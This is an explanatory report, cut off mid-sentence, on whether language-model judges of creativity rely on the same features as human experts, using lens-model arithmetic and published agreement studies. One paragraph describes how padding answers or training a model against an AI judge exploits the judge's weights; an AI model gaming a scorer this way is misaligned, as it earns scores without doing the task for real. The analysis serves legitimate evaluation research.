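# Do AI judges rate creativity on the same features as human experts?

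## How people and language models score creativity

Psychologists usually measure creativity by giving people an open-ended task and having raters score the answers. In the past few years, researchers have begun using large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to do the scoring.

One such task asks for ways to help people with learning impairments retain information. Suppose someone suggests putting flashcards on a phone's lock screen, and an expert and a language model both rate the idea 4 out of 5 for originality. The scores are hypothetical, but the idea is based on one discussed in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini justified its rating of that idea by pointing to the use of a common tool in an unusual place. A human rater working on the same problem called an answer original "because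 it mimics the human encoding process for information", a reason based on how memory works. Matching scores therefore don't show whether the expert and the model judged the same properties of the answer.

In this report, an AI judge is a language model that scores a response, with or without a written reason. A feature is any property of the response that could affect the score, such as its length or the rarity of its idea. An expert is a rater with training in the domain, though many of the raters called experts in this literature fit that definition only loosely.

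### What the score is supposed to measure

Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in their review of the field, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, give the standard definition of a creative idea as one that is both novel and useful. Others write "original and effective", and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked for novelty, surprise and value. Raters often score only part of this. Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, told models to focus on the originality of the idea when rating sketches. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, asked for novelty and effectiveness together. Both teams report "creativity" scores, but these do not measure quite the same thing.

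The usual way to get human scores is based on the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts in a domain independently rate a set of products without being given criteria. Each applies their own sense of what is creative in the field, and their consensus serves as the measure. The technique has a good record of reliability, but by design it leaves the basis of each score unstated. Comparing an AI judge's scores with such ratings therefore shows whether they match, but not why the experts gave the scores they did.

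Experts are expensive, so most studies use a cheaper method called subjective scoring. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, describe the typical arrangement, in which a few raters, often undergraduates, get brief training and then score thousands of responses from 1 to 5. The training usually mentions three facets of originality: uncommonness (few people would give the response), remoteness (the response is far from everyday ideas), and cleverness (the response shows insight or wit).

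The facets overlap, but a solution can rate high on one and low on another. Laverghetta and colleagues told their models that a unique solution may be merely strange, and that a common one can still score well if it is presented cleverly.

The definition of an expert varies widely between studies. Laverghetta and colleagues took their reference scores from raters with formal training in engineering, at least three per response. The 72 "experts" whose reasoning they studied were workers on the recruitment site Prolific with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Such a degree, in chemistry for example, does not make someone a specialist in learning impairments. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026), the raters were two university students who trained until their scores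 agreed consistently with those of experienced raters.

### The common tasks

Most of the evidence comes from the alternative uses task, in which people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object. For a brick, building a house is a typical answer, and *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives a paperweight as a more creative one. Answers are a few words long.

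A good solution to a design problem has to be feasible as well as original. The problems that Laverghetta and colleagues used cover disability, transport and social systems such as access to clean water. Science and engineering undergraduates supplied more than 7,000 solutions.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 human-written short stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five language models. Raters scored the stories on overall creativity and ten related qualities.

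In drawing tasks, people turn an incomplete shape into a picture. Orwig and Beaty sampled 1,500 of these sketches from a large archive. They also used 992 images that the image generator DALL-E 3 made from word sets that participants wrote.

The tasks differ in how many features a judge could use. A five-word suggested use for a brick has few features beyond its length and topic, while a story also has a plot, a voice, a rhythm and an ending. Two judges can therefore much more easily give a story the same score based on different features.

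### From word vectors to prompted models

The earliest automatic scorers simply counted words. The next step was semantic distance, which rests on the theory that creative thinking connects remote concepts. A computer program reads a large body of text and represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, such that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. "Hammer" ends up near "nail" and far from "tissue". The distance between the object and the answer is then

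distance = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between their two vectors. Domanti and colleagues give a worked case. For the object "shovel" and the answer "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase", the angle is 68 degrees, the cosine is .37 and the distance is .63.

This formula measures remoteness but does not measure cleverness. Beaty and Johnson cite an experiment in which people were told to give common, creative or random answers. The random answers had the greatest distance, followed by the creative ones and then the common ones.

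Longer answers raised a further problem, because the program has to combine several word vectors into one. When Beaty and Johnson added the vectors together, wordier answers got lower distances (a correlation of −.25 with word count), while human raters gave wordier answers higher scores (.41). Multiplying the vectors number by number changed the correlation between distance and word count to .47. Because the new formula rewarded length, as the human raters did, the correlation between semantic distance and human ratings went from −.37 to .91. The well-known .91 figure relates statistical estimates of 171 people's overall performance, pooled over several distance measures and four raters, not single answers. For single answers, Saretzki and colleagues cite earlier results between .23 (Hebrew) and .52 (English).

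Researchers next built trained scorers by fine-tuning existing language models, that is, continuing their training on answers paired with human ratings. The two best-known systems, OCSAI and CLAUS, both score alternative uses. OCSAI was trained on about 27,000 rated responses, and in 2023 its scores correlated at .81 with human ratings on held-out answers from the same datasets as its training data. CLAUS was trained on about 137,000 rated responses in 12 languages, and anyone can run it through *CAP*, a free website for giving and scoring creativity tests.

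The newest method involves no fine-tuning. A researcher describes the task to a general-purpose model and asks it for a score, sometimes including a few scored examples in the prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 reached .53 on alternative uses without examples and .66 with them. A fine-tuned scorer can learn any feature that happened to predict its raters' scores. Because a prompted model gets few or no ratings for the task, the features it uses come from its general training and the wording of the prompt.

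### How closely the scores agree

Most studies report agreement as a correlation, written *r*. It is 1 when the two sets of scores have a perfect rising linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two sets have in common, so an *r* of .60 means they share 36%. The variants Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ compare only the order in which judges rank the responses, and τ is usually lower than *r* or ρ on the same data.

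Correlation does not reflect how high or low the scores are overall, so a judge that scores everything one point higher than people do can still have a correlation of 1 with their scores. In Orwig and Beaty's data, people rated the AI-generated images 2.39 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. The models rated the hand-drawn sketches lower than people did, with every model averaging below 2.2 and people averaging 2.95. Huang and colleagues therefore warn that a high correlation does not make a model's scores interchangeable with human ones.

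Human raters also disagree with one another, and inter-rater reliability measures how much. A common measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is close to 1 when scores vary mainly because the responses differ, and lower when raters score the same response differently. Averaging scores over several raters raises the ICC. It ranged from .79 to .90 across the eight studies that Saretzki and colleagues pooled. Reliability is much lower for single crowd workers. In *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, a related coefficient for individual raters was .25, compared with .40 in an earlier pool of raters for human sketches.

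Many authors treat agreement between human raters as the best an AI judge can be expected to achieve; *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls it "the practical ceiling". That study's comparison favors the model more than it appears to, because it compares the model's correlation with the average of three raters to the typical correlation between two individual raters, and an average is more reliable than one person's ratings. If three raters correlate with each other at .57, a fourth rater of the same quality would correlate at about .67 with their average.

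That arithmetic matters for the strongest recent claim of parity, which comes from *InsightPro* (2026). Three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities. Their scores correlated with one another at .57 on average, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with theirs at .59. Astra matched the experts if .59 is the average of its correlations with each expert, but fell slightly short if it is the correlation with their mean score. The judge in *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, fell short more clearly. On alternative uses, its scores correlated at .57 to .64 with the mean of two trained raters, whose scores correlated with each other at .67 to .84.

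| Task | Human raters | AI judge | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses, German | Two or more trained raters per study | CLAUS (trained) | *r* = .46 | Saretzki and colleagues |
| Same | Same | OCSAI (trained) | *r* = .66 | Saretzki and colleagues |
| Same | Same | GPT-4 (prompted) | *r* = .55 | Saretzki and colleagues |
| Alternative uses, Italian | Two trained students | OCSAI (trained) | *r* = .59 on human answers, .28 with AI answers included | Domanti and colleagues |
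| Alternative uses | Two trained raters | Qwen3.6-27B (prompted) | ρ = .57 to .64 | *Breaking Homogeneity* |
| Design problems | Three or more raters with engineering training | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku (prompted) | *r* = .60 to .67, or .74 to .76 with examples | Laverghetta and colleagues |
| Short stories by people | 115 volunteers, mostly non-specialists | Llama 3.3 70B (prompted) | τ = .23 | Tutone and colleagues |
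| AI-generated images | Three trained raters | Six models from spring 2026 (prompted) | *r* = .57 to .68 | Orwig and Beaty |
| Sketches | About 50 trained raters | The same six models | *r* = .29 to .68 | Orwig and Beaty |
| Research ideas | Three experts | GPT-6 Astra (prompted) | *r* = .59 | *InsightPro* |

GPT-6 Astra is the only judge in the table close to the current frontier. GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 are several generations old, and OCSAI and CLAUS run on small or old base models.

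Agreement varies widely around the averages. In the German data, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from .20 on uses for car tyres to .84 on uses for a pen. Agreement can also be low on more demanding tasks. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites a correlation of .31 for a model that scored a complex, multi-step creativity task from a prompt with a few examples.

The two lowest correlations in the table need careful interpretation because in both cases the scores hardly varied, which limits how strongly they can correlate. The students in Domanti and colleagues' study gave 94% of all answers a 2. In the story study, Llama gave every AI-written story the maximum for creativity and averaged 4.90 out of 5 on the human-written ones. Each story also had only about two human ratings, which made the human scores less reliable. Noise probably explains some of the low correlation of .23, but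 removing it would hardly produce good agreement. Formula-based measures did even worse on these stories. One of them, the Creativity Index, calculates how much of a text does not appear word for word on the web, and it correlated at .07 with human creativity ratings.

On the design problems, two cheap models from 2024 predicted the engineers' consensus better than the Prolific raters with science degrees did. Those raters' scores correlated with the consensus at only .44 to .47.

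AI judges also agree with each other. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports a mean correlation of .77 among five models from five developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues found average correlations above .7 among four older models. Those models also correlated at .77 or better with an "oracle", but this was a set of AI-written answers sorted by the prompt that produced them, without human ratings. In the German data, GPT-4's scores were closer to OCSAI's (.73) than to the human ratings (.55). Some of this agreement arises because models' scores are more consistent than people's. Models also learn from much the same text, so agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

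### Three meanings of "attend to"

These figures don't show which features produced the scores, because two judges can give the same scores while relying on different features. Researchers often ask what a judge "attends to", a phrase that covers at least three claims.

"Attending to" a feature sometimes means mentioning it. Orwig and Beaty write that the models' reasoning text shows "what they attend to", and their evidence is a count of sentences about originality, visual quality and other features.

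Rating creativity on a feature can mean that the scores rise and fall with that feature. Human scores for the sketches correlate at .64 with the amount of drawing on the page. Raters could be rewarding the amount of drawing itself, or it could equally be that people with better ideas draw more.

In the strictest sense, a judge relies on a feature if changing only that feature would change the score. If adding ten words that contribute nothing to the lock-screen flashcards idea raises the model's score from 4 to 5, the score depends on length, even if the model's written reason mentions only clever combinations. Dependence is the main question here because the other two senses can hold without it. A judge can praise cleverness that didn't affect its score, and its scores can correlate with length only because longer answers tend to contain better ideas.

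"Attention" also has a technical meaning, which adds to the confusion. Most language models contain attention weights, numbers that set how much each part of the input feeds into the next step of the computation. *Simple Lines, Big Ideas* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it describes a drawing scorer with "interpretable attention". A large weight on one corner of a drawing does not by itself establish that changing that corner would change the score.

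## Why matching scores can rest on different features

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied which features doctors, teachers and weather forecasters rely on in their judgments, and their method works on language models with little change. Simple arithmetic shows how two judges can agree closely while relying on different features.

### A judgment as a weighted sum

The method treats a score as a weighted sum of features:

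J = b₀ + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + bₖCₖ, or J = b₀ + Σ bᵢCᵢ

Here J is the score and each C is a feature, which psychologists call a cue. The weight bᵢ is the number of points the score gains when feature i rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. The constant b₀ sets the general level of the scores. Researchers usually standardize the features first, rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because points per word can't be compared with points per unit of rarity.

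The formula is the usual mathematical version of the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, give the example of a forecaster who infers tomorrow's weather from today's temperature and rainfall. These cues stand between the forecaster and the weather like a lens. Each cue has some real relation to tomorrow's weather, and the forecaster gives it a weight that may or may not fit that relation.

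Kenneth Hammond first applied the model to clinical work in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' results on a standard IQ test was .47. Hammond also worked out how strongly each inkblot score related to the tested IQs and to the estimates.

Estimating a judge's weights in this way is called policy capturing. The judge scores many responses, a researcher measures each response's features, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the scores. The judge doesn't have to explain anything, which is useful because people's accounts of their own weights only partly match the fitted ones. The idea is older than the lens model. In his 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes traces it to a 1923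 paper in which Henry Wallace, later US vice president, proposed using linear models to find out what was on "the corn judge's mind".

Modeling a judge's scores as a weighted sum of features doesn't assume that the judge computes that sum. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judge's output without copying the thought process. A single set of weights also hides any changes in which cues the judge relies on from one case to the next, a limitation that Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber discuss in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (2026). Neither point rules out using the weights to study reliance, which concerns only how the score responds to the features. But the weights have to be accurate, which is difficult to achieve.

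Estimating how much weight an expert gives each feature takes many scores. Dawes says it takes 15 to 20 observations per feature before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights. By that rule, the 72 research ideas that three experts scored for *InsightPro* would support about four features. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, had the same problem with a much larger dataset of 29,347 chatbot responses, which 1,396 crowdworkers rated in late 2023. Across the whole group, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities the survey had asked about, such as factuality and creativity. But the typical participant had held only six conversations, and the estimates of individual people's weights were poor. An AI judge can score thousands of responses cheaply, so researchers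 can usually estimate its weights much better than those of the expert it is supposed to match.

### Two judges with swapped weights

Suppose an expert and an AI judge both score answers to the alternative uses task on two standardized features, the rarity of the idea (D) and the amount of detail (L). The numbers are invented. The expert's score depends mostly on rarity and the model's mostly on detail:

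expert = 0.9D + 0.1L

model = 0.1D + 0.9L

Suppose also that rarity and detail have a correlation ρ of .8, perhaps because people with an unusual idea need more words to explain it.

The correlation between the two scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each feature has a variance of 1, and the covariance between the features is ρ. The variance of the expert's score is therefore

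0.9² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × ρ = .82 + .18ρ,

and the model's score has the same variance. The covariance between the scores is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) × ρ = .18 + .82ρ.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the judges.

| Correlation between rarity and detail (ρ) | Covariance of the scores (.18 + .82ρ) | Variance of each score (.82 + .18ρ) | Correlation between expert and model |
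|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | .836 | .964 | .87 |
| 0 | .180 | .820 | .22 |
| −.5 | −.230 | .730 | −.32 |

A correlation of .87 is higher than any AI judge reached in the table of published results above. But on these answers, a judge who scored only rarity and a judge who scored only detail would correlate at .80.

The expert and the model disagree from the start, but only on unusual answers. For a terse and very original use for a brick, such as "grind into pigment", with D = 1.5 and L = −1, the expert's score is 1.25 and the model's is −0.75. For a long, careful description of a garden wall, with D = −1 and L = 1.5, the expert's score is −0.75 and the model's is 1.25. If the features follow a normal distribution, the judges differ by at least 0.8 points, or about 0.8 of a standard deviation, on roughly one answer in nine. Their scores are closer on the other eight, which keeps the correlation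 high.

The other two rows of the table show how agreement changes when the same judges rate different answers. AI-written answers are the obvious example. A language model can elaborate a common idea as easily as a rare one, so the amount of detail in its answers may carry almost no information about rarity. The correlation between detail and rarity then drops toward zero, and agreement between the judges falls to .22.

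Selection can even make the correlation between rarity and detail negative among shortlisted answers. If contest organizers shortlist the answers with the highest total of rarity and detail, an answer with a common idea needs a lot of detail to qualify, while one with a rare idea can qualify with less.

In Domanti and colleagues' study, OCSAI's agreement with the raters fell by half once the pool included AI answers. This could have happened because features that were correlated before were no longer correlated in the larger pool. The raters' tendency to give nearly every answer the same score could also explain the drop, and the agreement figures alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

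Stricter tests of agreement have the same limitation. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and checked whether agreement within the group changed. The model could pass for a human annotator on film ratings, but not on the truthfulness of political statements. This test is stricter than a single correlation with the average rating, but it still compares only the labels, so a model could meet it by relying on a feature that merely correlates with what the people were judging.

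### The lens model equation

In Brunswik's model, one side of the lens is a real outcome, such as the weather. Creativity has no comparable outcome, so the expert's scores have to serve as the criterion. Researchers on conflict in the 1960s similarly used one person's judgments as the criterion for another's. More recently, *Testing the validity and reliability of the Matching Familiar Figures Test-2021* compared people's evaluations of jobs with those of a "gold standard" participant. It reported the correlation between their evaluations (median .86) and the total difference between their weights.

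To apply the model here, a researcher fits one regression to the expert's scores and another to the AI judge's, using the same measured features in both. The correlation between the judges then splits exactly into two parts:

r = G R₁ R₂ + C √(1 − R₁²) √(1 − R₂²)

- R₁ is the correlation between the expert's actual scores and the scores that the expert's regression predicts. It falls if the expert is inconsistent, uses features that nobody measured, or combines features in a way that a weighted sum can't reproduce.
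- R₂ is the same thing for the AI judge.
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two sets of predicted scores.
- C is the correlation between the leftovers, the parts of the two judges' scores that the regressions fail to predict. (It has nothing to do with the cues C₁, C₂ and so on.) A positive C suggests that both judges respond to some unmeasured feature, or that they use the measured ones in the same nonlinear way.

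Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics from 259 settings in which judgments were compared with a real outcome instead of an expert's ratings. On average, the correlation between judgment and outcome was .55, G was .81, R was about .80 for both judgments and outcomes, and C was only .05. C was higher where judges had to find the cues themselves (.13) than where the experimenter supplied them (.03), and higher in settings with experts (.17) than in those with novices (.03). Someone reading a short story also has to find the cues, and an experienced editor may notice some that no researcher thought to measure. Studies of creativity should therefore expect C to reflect part of what the judges share.

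A high matching index, G, doesn't show that two judges rely on the same features in the same way. G removes the effect of inconsistency, but it compares the scores that the two fitted policies predict, rather than their weights. When features move together, very different weights predict nearly the same scores. In the swapped-weights example, the two features determine both scores completely, so R₁ and R₂ are 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and G equals .87 even though the weights are reversed.

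Statisticians have known for decades that different feature weights can produce nearly the same scores. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general conditions equal weights can replace regression weights with almost no loss of accuracy. In the example, a judge with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would correlate with the expert at .97 when the features correlate at .8, but at .78 if the features were unrelated. Waller, in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, showed that with three or more features, for any set of weights other than the best-fitting one, infinitely many other sets fit equally well.

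Leaving a feature out makes G more misleading still. Suppose the researcher measures detail but has no measure of rarity. The regression then credits detail with whatever rarity contributes through their correlation. The expert's weight on detail comes out as 0.1 + 0.9 × .8 = .82, and the model's as 0.9 + 0.1 × .8 = .98. Both judges now appear to reward detail heavily. With only one feature in the regressions, the two sets of predictions rise and fall together perfectly, so G is exactly 1. The missing rarity turns up in the leftovers, where C is also 1:

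r = (1 × .835 × .998) + (1 × .550 × .061) ≈ .87

The total is correct, and the matching index is perfect. The expert in this example gives detail a true weight of 0.1 and appears to score almost entirely by word count.

A better approach is to compare the weights themselves, for example by treating each judge's weights as a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between them. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the cosine is .18 ÷ .82 = .22, which is also what G would be if the features were unrelated. This comparison requires precise weights, but correlated features make the estimates less precise. When two features correlate at .8, the variance of each estimated weight is 1 ÷ (1 − .8²), or about 2.8 times what it would be with unrelated features. To make up for that, a researcher needs about 2.8 times as many scored responses, or a set of responses written so that rare ideas are sometimes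 terse and common ones sometimes elaborate.

The two judges may use different sets of features. Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* extends the lens model equation to cover that case. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a second lens inside the language model, between what the network represents and the answer it gives.

### When noise hides shared features

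Low agreement is just as ambiguous as high agreement. Suppose an expert and a model weight the features identically (G = 1), but the expert is less consistent (R₁ = .7) than the model (R₂ = .9). If C is 0, their scores correlate at 1 × .7 × .9 = .63. If they instead have the swapped weights (G = .87) and the expert is slightly more consistent (R₁ = .8), the correlation is .87 × .8 × .9, which is also .63. The two cases can't be distinguished from the correlation alone.

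Researchers can estimate how much noise has lowered a correlation by using the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of judge 1 × reliability of judge 2)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between two sets of scores produced by the same procedure. Suppose a single human rater has a reliability of .40, the figure *PainterBench* cites for sketches, and an AI judge has a reliability of .90. Even if the AI judge shared the rater's standards perfectly, their scores would correlate at only .60, the square root of .40 × .90. A mediocre-looking correlation of .54 therefore becomes .54 ÷ .60 = .90 after correction for reliability.

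The correction can also rule out noise as the main explanation for differences between AI and human scores. In the German data from Saretzki and colleagues, GPT-4's scores correlated at .55 with human ratings whose reliability ranged from .79 to .90. If GPT-4's scores were perfectly repeatable, the corrected correlation would be between .58 and .62. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and the human raters is therefore real disagreement about the answers, so they must use different features or combine them differently.

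The corrected correlation depends on which reliability figure is used. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argue that earlier reviews of lens model research had not properly corrected for problems in study design. Creativity ratings add another difficulty because researchers usually estimate reliability from how much raters disagree. If one expert consistently rewards humor and another consistently rewards feasibility, the formula treats their difference in taste as noise. The corrected correlation then describes agreement with an average expert, who may not judge the way any actual expert does.

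The correction also doesn't recover any information about features. In the sketch example, the corrected figure of .90 is barely above the .87 that the judges with swapped weights produced without any noise.

### Is accuracy enough?

Someone who only needs scores might argue that it doesn't matter how an AI judge weighs different features, as long as it gives the ratings an expert would have given.

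Dawes's article gives good evidence for that view. Faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at .19 with these later ratings in the 23 cases where the two could be compared. A regression that found the statistically best weights for test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached .38. Adding up the same three measures with equal weights, without any fitting, reached .48.

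Psychologists distinguish predictive validity from construct validity. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts some other measure, such as an expert's rating. Construct validity is whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. For Orwig and Beaty's sketches, a program that measured only the amount of drawing on the page would have correlated at .64 with the human creativity scores, close to the .68 of the best AI judge. Its scores would have respectable predictive validity, but they plainly wouldn't measure creativity.

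Predictive validity is enough for some purposes. Suppose a psychologist wants to rank 5,000 students' uses for a brick and has checked the AI judge against experts on a random few hundred of the answers. The remaining answers come from the same students doing the same task, and the students don't know how the scoring works. Rarity and detail will therefore correlate in the unchecked answers about as they did in the checked ones, and the AI judge should still agree with the experts. Dawes's students fit this description fairly well. He also had an outcome measured years later that did not depend on the judges under test, which creativity researchers rarely have.

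If the first condition fails and the responses are no longer of the same kind, the earlier check is no longer good evidence that the judge's scores will match the experts'. A judge validated on undergraduates' answers may later score answers from professionals, children or chatbots, in which the features are correlated differently. Even if the pool stays the same and the scores match well on average, the model in the example consistently marks down people who write short, original answers. That may be tolerable in a study of group averages, but it is harder to defend in a school admissions test.

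The second condition is that nobody optimizes for the score. In the swapped-weights example, padding an answer until its detail rises by two standard deviations adds 1.8 points to the model's score and 0.2 to the expert's. Padding is also far easier than having a better idea, so anyone who learns how the judge behaves will concentrate on adding detail. The highest-scoring answers will then increasingly be the ones on which the expert and the model disagree most. Training a language model to earn high scores from an AI judge optimizes for the score in the same way, automatically and over many thousands of attempts. A correlation measured before the optimization began is of little use in predicting this, because it came from answers that were not yet written to raise the judge's score.

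### Comparing weights in court and credit decisions

Weller and Barkett (2026) compared weights as well as outcomes in *Whose Alignment?*, a study of organizational decisions rather than creativity. They used a method based on the lens model to examine whether language models reach decisions in the way that a particular organization does.

The first organization Weller and Barkett studied was the European Court of Human Rights. They had GPT-5.4-mini code 1,000 of its decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation, for 45 yes-or-no features, such as delays or problems with access to a lawyer. Ten language models then decided the same cases. Weller and Barkett fitted one regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's, then compared the court's weights with each model's using cosine similarity. The models included the GPT-5.4 family, Grok 4.1 Fast and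 Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer systems have since surpassed.

The cosines ranged from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to .84 for GPT-5.4-mini and were unrelated to price or general benchmark scores. Across the ten models and three versions of the prompt, the cosine correlated at .85 with accuracy, so in this task agreement on outcomes was a good guide to agreement on weights. The lens model equation predicts this when features are not too strongly correlated with each other, because more closely matched weights raise the overall correlation.

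The results were different for the bank data, a sample of 600 German consumer credit decisions, half good risks and half bad, drawn from a well-known set of 1,000. None of the five models tested had weights with a cosine similarity above .06 to the bank's, and their accuracy ranged from 44% to 54%. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracies were similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%.

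Weller and Barkett present this as a case of different policies producing nearly identical accuracy. The case is weak because rejecting every applicant would also have scored 50% on the balanced sample. A change in b₀ is also enough to produce different approval rates, even if the weights are the same. A convincing case would need two models that both predict the bank's decisions well but use different features.

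The researchers also tried to change the models' weights by describing the organization's policy in the prompt and marking each feature as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. On the court cases, this raised GPT-5.4-nano's cosine from −.21 to about .70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −.06 to about .63. On the credit cases, no model's cosine exceeded .21. The models adopted some of the bank's weights, and the average share of weight on the applicant's checking account rose from .18 to .35. But the share on foreign-worker status, which had counted in the bank's historical decisions, fell in four of the five models.

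A model's importance ratings could also differ from the weights fitted by the regression. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, but the attribute's share of the model's fitted weights was .15 without the bank's policy in the prompt and .03 with it.

Like any captured policy, these weights cover only the additive effects of the features that someone chose to code. Weller and Barkett also used ridge regression, which shrinks weights and tends to spread them across correlated features, so two judges who rely on different features in a correlated pair can look more alike than they are. The 45 features only partly predicted the court's own decisions, with the regression scoring .71 on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

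Copying the organization's weights was not always a good goal, either. The bank's past decisions gave about as much weight to an applicant's sex and marital status as to housing, so a model that matched them perfectly might reproduce discrimination. Creativity researchers would face a milder version of this problem if their experts turned out to reward length, because an AI judge that matched the experts' features would make the same mistake.

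## What human experts say they look for, and how far it can be trusted

Estimating how much weight an expert puts on each feature takes many more scores than most experts ever give. Asking experts for their reasons is far quicker, and some comparisons of human and AI judges use those reasons as the human standard. This assumes that experts care about roughly the same things and that the reasons they give are the ones that affected their scores, and both assumptions are doubtful.

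### How researchers collect and code reasons

The simplest method is to ask for a short written justification with each score, as Laverghetta and colleagues did with their Prolific raters. This ties each reason to one response, but raters may write the reason after they have made up their minds. Interviews allow follow-up questions, but they usually involve fewer raters and take place some time after the rating. In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind as they work. This relies less on memory, but talking can change how a person judges. Early think-aloud studies, such as one by Gilhooly and colleagues in 2007, had people invent alternative uses rather than rate them.

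Researchers then sort the text into categories. Usually two or more people read a sample, draw up a list of categories with definitions, label the reasons separately and check how often their labels agree. Software can do the labeling instead, but less accurately. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect when chatbot users had asked for shorter or longer answers, and a person who hadn't seen the rules labeled a sample of the same comments. About three quarters of the comments the rules flagged were requests of this kind, but the rules caught only about a fifth of all such requests. People often refer to a feature indirectly, so automated counts of how often raters mention it can be far too low.

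In *Creative evaluation*, Orwig and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge ideas rather than which qualities they name. Two online samples, of 50 and 626 people, rated the novelty and effectiveness of alternative uses for objects and briefly described how they had made each rating. Software then measured how often the descriptions contained sensory details and words about the past or future. Other researchers cite the study as evidence that raters who agree on a score often reach it by different processes. For instance, one person might remember seeing a shoe used as a doorstop, while another tries to picture it. But the study relied on people's descriptions, and two people can describe the same process in different words.

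### What writers and lay readers cite

The most detailed comparison of the reasons experts and lay readers give comes from a study of fiction, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). The experts were 28 writers. Nearly all of them held or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing, and most had published in literary magazines. The lay judges were 131 college-educated Prolific workers. Both groups read pairs of excerpts, each up to 450 words long, that had the same content and imitated the same well-known author. One of the 28 writers had written one excerpt, and a language model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro) had written the other. Without knowing which was which, the judges chose the better excerpt and explained their choice in two to five sentences, with quotations.

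The lay judges mostly wrote about whether an excerpt flowed well, was organized and was easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without saying what made them so. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. The experts wrote 126 words on average, against 79 for the lay judges, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery, syntax and whether the tone was justified. Different experts often picked out the same detail. In an imitation of Cheryl Strayed, two of them cited the comparison of a color to an enamel-blue pot.

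Some of this contrast may only be a difference in vocabulary, since the experts had all taught undergraduate writing classes and had practice explaining why a passage works. But the two groups also differed in which excerpts they chose. By majority vote, the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay judges in only 44.0%. The experts also agreed with each other much more, with a kappa between .41 and .67, compared with .07 to .22 for the lay judges (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts must have been responding to something that the lay judges didn't notice or didn't mind.

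The experts' explanations don't show why they first preferred human writing. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI excerpts in 62% of pairs. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had made the earlier AI texts recognizable. If so, the experts may have been reacting more to cliché than to the interiority and point of view they wrote about. They did criticize overwriting, but when an explanation mentions voice, imagery and overwriting together, readers can't tell how much each one counted.

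### How much raters differ

Long and Pang (2015), in *Rater effects in creativity assessment*, studied why raters disagree. They collected 2,160 ratings from 45 raters in three groups, along with written reasons for the ratings, answers to questions about the rating process and 12 in-depth interviews.

For the scores they used generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. If every rater scores every response, the dependability of the average of *n* raters is

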